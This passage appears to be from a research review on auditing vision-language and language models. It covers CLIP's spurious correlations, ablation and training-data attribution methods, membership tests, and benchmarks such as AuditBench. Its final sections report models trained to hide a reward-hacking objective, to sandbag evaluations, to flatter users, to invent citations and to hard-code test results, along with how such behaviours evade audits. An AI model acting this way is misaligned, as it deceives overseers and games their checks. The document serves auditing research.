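| Concert hall | 3 × 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.16 − 0.14 | 0.02 | Yes |
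| Red curtain | 5 × 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.11 − 0.15 | −0.04 | No |

The violin feature contributes most, but we would expect it from the text. The red curtain feature is the most active and is unrelated to the text, but it hardly contributes. The concert hall feature is the only one that is influential and that we wouldn't expect from the text.

Like SPELUNKA's captioner, MobileCLIP-S2 has its own associations. If it also associates violinists with concert halls, it may give that feature a match score of 0.10, and the rule will not flag the feature. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

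They used strength instead of attribution to look for active features that matched no category name in the largest version of ImageNet. They found features for clip art, video-game graphics, US states, watermarks and car logos.

### More than 220 failures in CLIP

Dreyer and colleagues used a second rule to find mistakes. It compares a feature's attribution with its usual value. For each ImageNet class, they measured how much every feature contributed to the match between the class name and about 200 pictures of that class. They then looked at pictures of other things that CLIP matched strongly with the name. If a feature normally contributes 0.010, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and contributes 0.030 to the match for one of these pictures, it is four standard deviations above normal. The rule flags any feature more than three standard deviations above normal, provided it is active in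 at least ten such pictures, and a person then reviews it.

This produced more than 220 failure cases of four kinds. Ambiguous words such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine, accounted for 76. Another 78 involved compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", where a picture may fit only part of the name. In 21 cases CLIP responded to writing in the image, and 57 involved spurious correlations.

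About two thirds of the cases therefore concern the wording of the query more than anything CLIP has wrongly learned. Fuller descriptions raised the AUROC for telling the right pictures from the misleading ones by 0.135 for ambiguous words and 0.060 for compound nouns, but made no difference for spurious correlations. It is unclear how many of the 57 spurious correlations were new, because the test set for them includes 50 that other researchers had already found in ImageNet.

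When CLIP compared pictures with texts, it resisted spurious correlations better than classifiers trained on its image embeddings. The classifiers did better with ambiguous words and writing.

### Redness and skin cancer

Dreyer and colleagues examined the risk from such classifiers in a medical case. They took WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for images of skin lesions, and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other lesions. The training set had 3,629 images of melanoma and 4,000 of other lesions.

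Two of the features that contributed most to the classifier's output responded to red or pink colouring in the background, with average contributions of 4.9% and 2.8%. To test whether the classifier relied on redness, the researchers doubled the red channel in the test images. Accuracy on melanoma fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier had learned to treat redness as evidence against melanoma.

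With the added red, the classifier missed 40.1% of melanomas, up from 19.5%. The average of the two accuracies fell only from 74.3% to 71.4%, so it would hide most of the problem, as it did for the X-ray classifier.

The researchers then trained a second classifier that was less able to use redness. To find a "red" direction, they subtracted the average embedding of images with little red from that of images with a lot of red. During training they shifted each embedding by a random amount along this direction to make redness a less reliable clue. When they added red to the test images, the new classifier's accuracy on melanoma fell by only 5.1 percentage points, compared with 20.6 for the first. One of the two colour features now counted towards melanoma, which would make medical sense if it responded to the colour of the lesion itself.

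The colour test changes the colour of both the lesion and the skin around it. It is good evidence that the classifier relied on redness, but the evidence that the *background* was responsible comes mainly from looking at what activates the two features.

The test also does not show that WhyLesion-CLIP itself had a harmful association. A model of skin images ought to represent redness. The classifier learned from its own training images to treat redness as a sign of a harmless lesion, so it may have amplified a shortcut that WhyLesion-CLIP only made possible. In the X-ray case, by contrast, Kauffmann and colleagues found that writing on the X-rays made their PubMedCLIP embeddings similar before any classifier used them.

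### Reliance on writing in images

CLIP's tendency to read text in pictures is easier to trace to the model itself. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible in five CLIP models. They trained a sparse dictionary that keeps each head's features separate. They identified a head as text-reading if the pictures that activate its features look unlike one another, because they share only the presence of text, and if those features respond mainly to the parts of a picture that contain writing.

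The researchers stopped the heads they had identified from passing information from the picture to the summary that becomes CLIP's embedding. They tested this on four sets of pictures with misleading words, such as a cat with "Goose" written across it. The unaltered models named the object correctly in 45.6% to 57.7% of cases, depending on the set, and the altered models in 70.8% to 76.7%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell only slightly, from 81.5% to 81.1%.

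Removing these heads changed CLIP's tendency to favour a word over an object and little else, which is strong evidence that CLIP relies on them for this behaviour. Liu and colleagues found the heads partly by looking for features whose top pictures do not look alike. An auditor who examined only the clearest-looking features would have skipped them.

### When internal associations and answers differ

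*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* reports that the four generative vision-language models it studied sometimes answered "male" when their internal activity leaned "female". The researchers used an image generator to make pictures of people whose gender was impossible to see, usually 60 for each of 15 occupations, and a person checked every picture.

When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost always used neutral words. When they had to guess "male" or "female", they mostly chose "male", even for several jobs that women usually do:

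| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Male" answers, range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1% | 100% |
| Florist | 66.0% | 82–88% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 72–97% |
| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 12–40% |

To measure the internal association, the researchers compared the activity for each patch of a picture with a list of 21 female and 21 male words and found the 20 closest words. The patch's score is the number of female words minus the number of male words, divided by 20. If 14 of the closest words are female, the score is (14 − 6) / 20 = 0.4. They then averaged the scores of the 5% of patches that scored most strongly in either direction.

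For firefighters, the activity leaned male from the first layers to the last. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it leaned female in the middle layers, but this lean shrank sharply towards the last layers, and the models usually answered "male". A version of Qwen2-VL without instruction training showed a milder form of this pattern, so instruction training probably did not create it.

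The researchers also tested whether the internal association affected the answers. In layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, they removed the direction that separates female words from male ones. There were only 20 pictures per occupation. The number that the model called female fell from 13 to 6 for nurses, from 12 to 8 for preschool teachers, and from 10 to 8 for librarians. The change for librarians could easily be chance.

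The insertion test had a clearer result. The researchers calculated a female direction from pictures of women and men and added it to the middle layers. They tested three occupations for which the activity leaned female but the usual answer was "male". As they added more of the direction, Qwen2-VL's "female" answers rose from about 22% to 100%. Adding a random direction of the same size changed almost nothing. The model can therefore use a female signal from these layers if it is strong enough. The association that the pictures themselves produce may be too weak to overcome the model's tendency to answer "male".

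Neither guess is right for these pictures, and few products would force a model to guess. The internal association matters more in image search. In a small retrieval test, 70% to 80% of the closest matches for pictures of florists and preschool teachers of ambiguous gender were pictures of women. But the women in the comparison pictures were indoors and the men were outdoors, so the matches may reflect the setting.

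### Finding associations in the weights

The methods described so far start from particular pictures. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, instead looked for links between concepts in a model's general structure. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse network that imitates part of the computation in every layer, using features from that layer and earlier ones. Its weights stay fixed after training, so the researchers can calculate how strongly one feature feeds into another without choosing an image.

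Such a link can be strong between two features that are never active together, in which case it has no effect. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply its weight by the share of cases in which both features are active:

$$\hat w_{s\to t}=\Pr(s\text{ and }t\text{ are both active})\times w_{s\to t}$$

The resulting network of features and links is called a concept circuit. Setting the ten most important features for each of 50 ImageNet classes to their average values lowered CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 22%. Removing random features did not lower it, and choosing features by link weight alone or joint activity alone lowered it only to about 50%. The measure that combines link weight and joint activity therefore identifies features that CLIP needs to recognise these classes.

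To find spurious correlations, the researchers look for features that are strongly linked to a class but rarely active in pictures of it. In an image classifier trained on ImageNet labels, this revealed links from "graffiti" to "freight car" and from "bird feeder" to "hummingbird". Other researchers had already found both links, which suggests that the method works, though two classes are a small test.

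The rule assumes that a feature is spurious if it seldom appears with the class. If nearly every hummingbird in the reference pictures were at a feeder, the feeder would be strongly linked to the class and often active with it, so the rule would classify it as part of the concept. The method can therefore miss the most consistent shortcuts, unless the auditor has pictures in which one appears without the other.

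Chen and colleagues also used circuits to reduce a classifier's reliance on a known shortcut, the background of a picture. They trained the classifier on CLIP's embeddings to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using a dataset in which most waterbirds appear on water. Removing features that appeared in the circuits for only one kind of background raised the classifier's accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48% to 71%, while its accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. The method required pictures sorted by background, so someone had to know about the shortcut first. The circuits cover attention only indirectly and would be a poor tool for studying the attention heads CLIP uses to read text.

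### What removal tests can show

Removing almost anything can disturb a model, so a change in output does not by itself show that the removed feature was responsible. An, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce bias in CLIP's image search by removing features linked to gender, age or race (*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*). They measured how far the top 1,000 results for neutral queries were from an even mix of people. The unaltered model scored about 20 for gender, and the score fell to 10.5 when they replaced its image embeddings with an autoencoder's reconstruction and removed the gender features.

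But the gender bias score also fell, to 10.6, when random features were removed, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from the reconstruction. The reconstruction also cut accuracy on ten easy ImageNet categories from 99.5% to 59.1%. The race and age features did have effects of their own. Removing the race features lowered the race score to 43.5, compared with 57.6 for removing random ones. Removing the age features reduced gender bias more than removing the gender features did, probably because many of the age features also responded to gender.

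Features can also substitute for one another. Suppose a classifier's score for "harmless" is the larger of two feature strengths, 1.1 for redness and 1.0 for a ruler in the picture. Removing redness lowers the score by only 0.1, and removing the ruler doesn't change it, but removing both lowers it by 1.1. Activation times gradient gives redness an attribution of 1.1 and the ruler 0. Neither removing one feature at a time nor activation times gradient shows that the ruler alone would produce almost the same score. An auditor could find this with an insertion test, by setting both features to zero and then adding the ruler.

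The best evidence on such backup routes comes from language models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attention heads that help GPT-2 Small choose the right name in a sentence. Removing them changes the right name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

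Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup component can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant one in any test that examines one component at a time in the intact model. They therefore measure each component's effect before and after removing the main ones, and look for effects that grow. An auditor would still need to know which components to remove first.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of these components oppose the main component all along, rather than switching on when it fails, and that their opposition weakens as its signal does. Of the 81 internal directions tested in four language models, 68 changed steadily with the strength of the main signal, and 52 of those opposed it. On either account, a removal test can make an important component look minor. But *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds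 that compensation is usually incomplete and that the most important components still stand out.

Ahmad and colleagues show that replacing a feature's value with zero, an average or a value from another input removes different amounts of the signal. One of the redness features in the skin-lesion study has an average strength of 1.17. In an image where its strength is 1.2, setting it to zero changes it a lot, but setting it to the average barely changes it. An auditor who used the average could wrongly conclude that redness had no effect on the model's output for that image.

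Attribution scores are another source of error. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested other scores for autoencoder features and found that they predicted the effects of insertion better than chance, but not the effects of removal. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) points out that even an actual removal may leave some of the information behind, or damage related information that the researcher meant to keep.

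Finally, the result depends on where in the network the researcher intervenes. Dreyer and colleagues intervened after CLIP's last main block, where no later block can compensate for a removed feature, but a test there does not show how earlier layers produced the feature. In Qwen2-VL, adding the female direction to the middle layers changed the model's answers, but adding it to the late layers did not. This may be partly because activity in the late layers is several times larger, so the same addition was relatively small.

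An auditor also cannot choose where to remove activity just by looking at the picture. *Where To Look?* (2026) measured each image patch's causal contribution in CLIP and in larger vision-language models. At every layer of CLIP's image encoder, these contributions were only weakly related to where the object was. Removing activity only at the patches that show a violin could therefore leave intact much of what the model uses to recognise it.

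## Tracing an association back to training examples

A removal test can show that a model relies on a feature, but not which training examples led it to do so. Training-data attribution is meant to identify those examples by estimating how much each example in the training data contributed to a particular output. An auditor who found that a model links violinists with concert halls could use it to look for the pictures responsible.

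### What retraining would show

The exact question is how an output would change if the model had never seen a given example. Write θ for the parameters of a model trained on all the data and θ<sub>−z</sub> for those of a model trained without example *z*. Let *L*(*q*, θ) be the loss on the output under study, *q*, which is lower the more strongly the model favours that output. The effect of *z* is then

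$$L(q,\theta_{-z})-L(q,\theta)$$

If this is positive, the model favours the output less without the example, so the example supported it.

The direct way to measure an example's effect is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models. Doing this for every pair in LAION-400M would take about 414 million training runs. Even small experiments are slow. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) deleted one class at a time from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and the retraining and comparison took about 207 hours.

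Retraining is also partly random. Two models trained on the same data from different starting points will differ slightly, and removing one example out of millions may change a model less than that. A researcher would have to average over several runs for each deleted example, which multiplies the computation again.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate a training example's effect from the finished model. They use the gradient of the example's loss, which shows how that loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The gradient is like a pull on the parameters, and when training is complete, the pulls of all the examples cancel out.

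If *z* disappears, its pull is missing and the remaining examples move the parameters to a new balance. How far they move depends on the curvature *H*, which measures how quickly the opposing pull builds up as the parameters change. With *n* training examples, the move is approximately

$$\theta_{-z}-\theta\approx\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Multiplying this by the gradient of the output's own loss gives the estimated effect on the output:

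$$L(q,\theta_{-z})-L(q,\theta)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q,\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, the strength of its link between violins and concert halls. It is trained on ten examples, each with a target value *t* and a loss of (θ − *t*)². The target is 0.2 for nine examples and 1.2 for the other. Training sets θ to the average target, 0.30.

The gradient of the unusual example is 2 × (0.30 − 1.2) = −1.8, and the curvature is 2. The formula predicts that deleting the example would change θ by −1.8 / (10 × 2) = −0.09. Retraining on the other nine gives 0.20, so the true change is −0.10. If the loss on the output under study is lowest at θ = 0.5, its gradient is 2 × (0.30 − 0.5) = −0.4, and the estimated rise in that loss is −0.4 × −0.09 = 0.036. The loss actually rises by 0.05, from 0.04 to 0.09. The estimate has the right sign and roughly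 the right size, but it approximates the loss curve with a straight line.

### Approximating the curvature

A model has a curvature value for every pair of its parameters. The calculation in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers about 600 million parameters, so a full table of these values would have 3.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> entries.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) avoids building this table. It ignores curvature between layers of the network. Within each layer, it combines two much smaller tables, one describing which inputs tend to be active together and the other which output gradients tend to occur together. A layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs has 4 million parameters, so its full table would have 16 trillion entries, while the two small tables have 4 million each. The small tables define a set of directions,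 and EK-FAC uses the gradients of individual examples to correct the curvature estimate along each one. It then divides the example's gradient along each direction by the sum of the corrected value and a small constant, which prevents division by numbers close to zero.

Yao and colleagues first tried other approximations. One approximated the inverse of the exact curvature in repeated steps, but the ten most influential examples after 10 steps had none in common with the ten after 160. Another, based on the gradients of 32 examples, produced very stable rankings but hardly changed the direction of the gradient it was supposed to correct, so in effect it ignored curvature. An auditor can therefore get the same list every time from a method that doesn't make the correction it was designed to make.

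The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum and that the curvature there is positive in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate both conditions.

They tested the estimates by retraining small language models. They removed every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact, trained a second model on the rest, and kept the test questions that only the original model got right. They then checked how many of the ten training sentences with the highest estimated influence contained the pattern or supported the fact. For one pattern, found in sentences such as "There are few cars", the share reached 86%. For words such as "himself", it was at most 30% in the largest model, although a simple keyword search found relevant sentences every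 time. For facts, it was at most 35%.

The low figure for facts may not be due entirely to flaws in the method. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things a fact connects, such as Paris without France. Removing the sentences that mentioned both, and many that mentioned only one, lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3% on facts with enough support in the data. The models could evidently answer many of the questions from indirect evidence. If image models learn associations in a similar way, a correct trace may lead to pictures that do not show the association.

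### Splitting influence among features

A list of influential pictures doesn't show what mattered in each one, such as the medicine bottle, the hand or the table in a photograph that may contain all three. Yao and colleagues' method, MOSAIC, divides a training example's influence among the features of a sparse autoencoder and assigns each share to particular words and parts of the image.

They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 with about 2 billion parameters, each for three tasks: captioning photographs taken by blind people, classifying findings on chest X-rays, and answering questions about everyday pictures. They then inserted an autoencoder with 8,192 features into a layer slightly past the middle of the language model. The layers above it received only the autoencoder's reconstruction, yet the models did their tasks nearly as well as before.

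Let *P*<sub>i</sub> be the product of the two gradients and the inverse curvature for training example *i*, and *r*<sub>itj</sub> the strength of feature *j* at position *t*, which is a piece of text or a patch of the image. The feature's share at that position is

$$A_{itj}=-r_{itj}\,\frac{\partial P_i}{\partial r_{itj}}$$

The minus sign is there because the researchers ask what would happen if the example counted for more, so a negative value means support. If a "bottle" feature has strength 2 on one patch, and *P*<sub>i</sub> rises by 0.03 per unit of strength, the patch's share is −0.06. Adding up the shares over a phrase or region gives the amount of the example's influence that passes through it.

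For a photograph of a medicine bottle, the most influential training examples included cough medicine and similar containers. Some of their influence passed through a feature for the wooden surface under the object, so an auditor might want to know whether the model relies partly on that surface to recognise medicine. In one X-ray case, the most influential example for a prediction about fluid in the lungs came from a question about a different condition, but its report described congested blood vessels, a closely related finding.

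To test whether the features matter, the researchers removed the 256 most influential ones. On the questions about everyday pictures, this changed 38.3% of Gemma's answers, compared with 8.3% when they removed the 256 most active features. Keeping only the 64 most influential features preserved 75.0% of the answers, compared with 48.3% when they kept only the 64 most active.

This is good evidence that the model uses these features, but not that MOSAIC found the right training examples. The influence ranking uses the gradient of the answer, while the rankings it was compared with used activity, frequency or chance. A ranking by strength times gradient, which needs no training examples, might have done as well. Yao and colleagues did not check the influence estimates against retraining, and they list this as future work.

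They also recalculated the influence after removing the image from the input. The ranking of features by importance stayed fairly similar, with rank correlations between 0.543 and 0.795 across the six combinations of model and task. For training examples, the correlations were between −0.797 and −0.564, so removing the image seems to nearly reverse their ranking.

Those negative numbers probably reflect how the lists were compared. MOSAIC first selects candidate examples by a less computationally demanding method, and the candidates with and without the image overlapped by at most 15%. If a missing example counts as having no influence, two lists with nothing in common have a rank correlation of about −0.86, whatever the order within each. Among the examples in both lists, the correlations ranged from about zero to 0.850. The image therefore strongly affects which examples the method retrieves,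 but there is little sign that it reverses their order.

These examples all come from the fine-tuning data. The models had learned what bottles and tables look like much earlier, from collections that Alibaba and Google have not published. MOSAIC also measures influence only through the parameters above the autoencoder, so it leaves out the image encoder. If the encoder had learned an unwanted association from the web, the method would still return a ranked list of fine-tuning examples, but that list could not include the true source.

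### Whole groups of examples

For most associations, the effect of a single example is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a collection has a thousand pictures of violinists in concert halls, and a model would learn to associate the two from any hundred of them. Deleting all thousand would remove the association, but deleting any one would change nothing, so the individual effects add up to zero.

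Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, stress that deleting an example, changing its weight and changing the whole data mixture need separate estimates. In one attempt to make a small language model less toxic by deleting the most influential documents, deleting the top 10% reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Deleting half reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common words and odd tokens in harmless text. Penalising particular tokens during training instead reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. This is a reason to trace influence to parts of an example, as MOSAIC does.

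Murata and colleagues estimate how a whole group of training images affects an image generator. They fine-tune the existing model to behave as if it had never seen the group, a process called unlearning, instead of retraining a model without it. They then compare how well the original and fine-tuned models account for a generated picture. On CIFAR-10, this method identified the same most influential class as retraining for 72.7% of pictures and took about two hours. Choosing the class whose images were most similar to the picture according to CLIP matched retraining for 66.2%. Adding up the scores of individual examples with an existing method matched it for 71.6%, but took 35 hours.

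In a harder test, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 60 artistic styles and tried to identify which of 16 mattered most for a picture. Agreement with retraining fell to 45.6%, compared with 33.8% for CLIP similarity. The "retrained" models also started from the public Stable Diffusion, which had already learned from LAION's pictures, so the test measures the influence of the fine-tuning images, as in MOSAIC.

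### Checking attribution for text-to-image models

Image generators allow a more direct check. If two diffusion models have nearly the same training data and start from the same random noise, they usually produce nearly the same picture. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) used this to test several attribution methods in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*. For each generated picture, they removed the 2% of training images that a method ranked highest, retrained the model from scratch, and generated the picture again from the same noise. They compared the changes with those from removing the same number of images at random.

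Their own method, TID, estimates how much deleting an example would alter the network's denoising steps around the generated picture. TIDE is a faster version that learns to imitate TID's rankings and takes milliseconds per picture. MUCS, an earlier method, fine-tunes the model to unlearn each generated picture and sees which training images the model then handles differently. The scores below are AUROCs, so 0.5 means no better than random removal:

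| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 (paintings) | MS-COCO (captioned photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity according to DINO | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

For paintings, visual similarity is clearly a poor guide to which training images influenced an output. For captioned photographs, the case closest to a public collection, the attribution method improves on similarity much less. All three datasets are tiny compared with LAION-5B. The test also removed many images at once, so it cannot confirm the rank of any single image.

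Other papers use different tests, so their scores are hard to compare. *FrED* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no access to a model's weights. It combines image similarity with a database of facts about artists and their connections. The paper tests whether the method's attribution scores predict how the output varies between models trained on different subsets of the data. FrED did better than other methods that don't use the weights, but an outsider would still need the training images to use it.

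Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, try to separate the training examples that supplied a picture's subject from those that supplied its style. They trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then had it draw red triangles. When they ranked the training images for shape or colour alone, the top-ranked image had the right property 91.0% of the time on average. Tracing each property separately is close to what an auditor of associations needs, but the score measures only whether the top-ranked image has the property, not whether it influenced the picture.

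### When the trace leads to one item

In the extreme case, an output depends on a single training item that the model has memorised.

*Captured by Captions* (2025) introduced CLIPMem, a score for how much a contrastive model memorises an image and its caption. The calculation starts with the similarity of the image and caption, minus their average similarities to unrelated captions and images. CLIPMem is this result for a model trained on the pair minus the result for a model trained without it. Suppose a photograph of a red chair has the caption "Anna's first recital". If the result is 0.22 for the model trained on this pair and 0.04 for the other, the pair's score is 0.18.

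Pairs like this one, whose caption does not fit the image, get the highest scores, which makes sense because nothing a model learns from other pictures would help it match the two. *MultiMem* (Wang, Boenisch and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to models that also handle sound and video. The most memorised items were those whose parts had little to do with one another. Reducing memorisation improved the models' performance, so good performance did not depend on these items. The training sets were small, though, and a model trained only a few times on each of billions of pairs may memorise far fewer of them.

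Text-to-image models can reproduce some training images exactly or almost exactly. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) summarises research linking this to dataset size, the number of duplicates and model capacity. Sometimes a model copies only part of an image, which is harder to detect. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) explains that a memorised prompt steers the denoising process towards the training image paired with it.

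This definition can miss memorisation of duplicated examples. If a collection contains 200 copies of a photograph, deleting one hardly affects the model, so the leave-one-out effect of each copy is close to zero even if the model can reproduce the photograph perfectly. To detect the memorisation, a researcher has to delete all the copies together.

A close copy is strong evidence about where an output came from. Attribution scores are much weaker evidence, and Liu and colleagues warn that these scores do not establish copying or a right to payment.

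### Testing for items in undisclosed data

When a developer has not disclosed its training data, an outsider can try a membership test, which checks for signs that the model was trained on a particular item, such as an unusually low loss on that item.

A model's behavior usually gives only weak evidence of whether a particular item was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that large language and vision-language models go through huge datasets only a few times, so they respond similarly to items they have and haven't seen.

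Many membership tests look better than they are because the known training items differ from the items used for comparison. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) used simple classifiers to try to separate the two groups by image properties alone, such as texture, without using the model being tested. On four image benchmarks, the classifiers reached AUROCs of 98.6% to 99.9%, higher than the best published membership tests on the three benchmarks that had such results. In one benchmark, the comparison pictures came from an image generator, so telling the groups apart mainly meant recognising AI-generated pictures.

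A fairer benchmark built from LAION largely avoids this problem. On it, the best published test identified 2.42% of the training items while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. If an auditor tested 100,000 images, 1,000 of them from the training data, the test would flag about 24 of those 1,000 and 990 of the rest, so nearly 98% of its positive results would be wrong.

Emelyanov and colleagues got much better results with their own test, up to an AUROC of 99.7%, on models they had fine-tuned on small datasets. They split the data at random, so the two groups did not differ systematically. But an item in a small, recent fine-tuning dataset leaves much clearer traces than one item among billions. The AUROC also fell to 65.8% when they trained the test on one family of models and applied it to another.

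It can also be unclear what counts as being in the training data. A model may not have been trained on a certain file but on a cropped copy of it, or on a different photograph of the same event. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) shows that the tests are unreliable even when close matches count. Someone who controls part of the dataset can choose items that make the test flag another item that was never there. A negative result also does not prove that the developer left an item out, as *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) acknowledges.

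Outsiders can improve their chances by testing many items from the same source together, which lets weak signals add up. They can also try to correct for differences between the two groups. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) does this by learning how the scores of unseen items vary with their content. A developer can do better by deciding at random, before training starts, which candidate items to include. The two groups then differ only by chance, although *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) warns that items included together can still affect one another's scores.

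## How much an audit that finds nothing can show

An audit may find nothing because the model has no hidden association of the kind the auditor looked for, or because it has one that the audit missed. To judge which is more likely, the auditor needs to know how often her method finds an association that exists. She can't measure this with an ordinary model, because she would need a complete list of what the model has learned. People who reviewed the cases VISTA flagged could count how many were real, but Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how many real cases VISTA missed.

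### Giving auditors a known answer

Researchers get around this problem by implanting a behaviour, which means training it into a model on purpose, as Liao and colleagues did with hostile attitudes towards companies. Auditors who do not know what the behaviour is then try to find it, and the researchers count how often the auditors succeed.

In earlier tests, reported in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on pictures with a planted cue, such as a hospital's tag on the hand X-rays of children before puberty, or a blurred background. To confirm that a classifier relied on the cue, they added it to other pictures and checked that the answer changed to the linked category more than 85% of the time. In a separate study, 200 people judged whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for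 use, with the help of one of three explanation methods or none. None of the methods helped people who had not been warned about planted cues. Only one helped those who had been warned, and only when the cue was visible. Some methods also pointed to a cue in classifiers that did not rely on it.

People do better when they can choose from a list. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes a benchmark with 12 triggers planted in an image classifier, including a smiley-face sticker that made it label 95.8% of pictures "bullfrog". People picked the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, but an auditor looking for an unknown association has no list to choose from.

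Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which scores its answers. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the reward model's biases and to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the language model without knowing the objective, using tools that included sparse autoencoders. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

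Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, studied a public replica of this model. They trained an add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it learned in fine-tuning. With the add-on, the replica described 16 of its 52 behaviours in its answers to 100 general questions, but it never mentioned the objective behind them. An audit can therefore find many of a model's behaviours and still miss the objective that causes them.

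Results from four teams are too few to give a detection rate, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. The outcome also depends on what the model is hiding. Shenoy and colleagues describe another exercise from 2025, in which models deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities and none of ten detection methods reliably identified them.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated investigator instead of human teams, so they could repeat the same audit many times. Their benchmark, AuditBench, came out in February 2026 and consists of 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours. For example, one model flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety.

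There are four model versions for each behaviour. Two learned it from 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other two from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Many of these models readily described their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They used a weaker method for half of the models, and for the other half a stronger one that explicitly penalises describing the behaviour.

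The investigator is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It can talk to the model under audit, and in most tests it also has an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and a language-model classifier decides whether any of them describes the implanted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of every model with each set of tools, so each overall success rate comes from 896 audits.

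With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tools were black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. In these tools, an auxiliary model writes many varied inputs, the audited model responds to all of them, and the investigator receives the whole set. The most effective one raised the success rate to 58.0%, and two similar ones reached 53.2% and 51.6%. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of audits, no better than conversation alone.

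White-box tools, which read or change a model's internal activity, helped on some models. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, success averaged 46.9% with the five white-box tools and 40.2% with conversation alone. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered success by three to four percentage points on average.

Sparse autoencoders added little for any of the four groups of models, although they helped in individual cases. In one model, conversation revealed a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 audits, and an autoencoder raised this to eight, but three other tools each revealed it in 14 or 15. These results add to doubts about how useful autoencoder features are, though the researchers tested only one published autoencoder, which its makers had trained on the original Llama model.

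The overall rates average over large differences between models. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups of models that had learned from documents. Since all four groups are the same size, its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the other two groups, which had learned from conversations. Some behaviours were also much easier to find than others. Using conversation alone, the investigator found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 17 of 64.

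### Evidence that the investigator does not use

A tool can turn up good evidence without helping the investigator reach the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One model, for example, cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. An autoencoder found a feature in it for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a strong hint, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. It is easier to check whether evidence fits a known behaviour than to guess the behaviour from the evidence.

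The investigator also often left tools unused. It never tried one of the black-box tools in two thirds of the audits that offered it. Other tools distracted the investigator. One white-box tool pushed the model's internal activity towards honest answers, but the altered model often reported faults it did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Its success rate with this tool was 22.3%, well below the rate for conversation alone.

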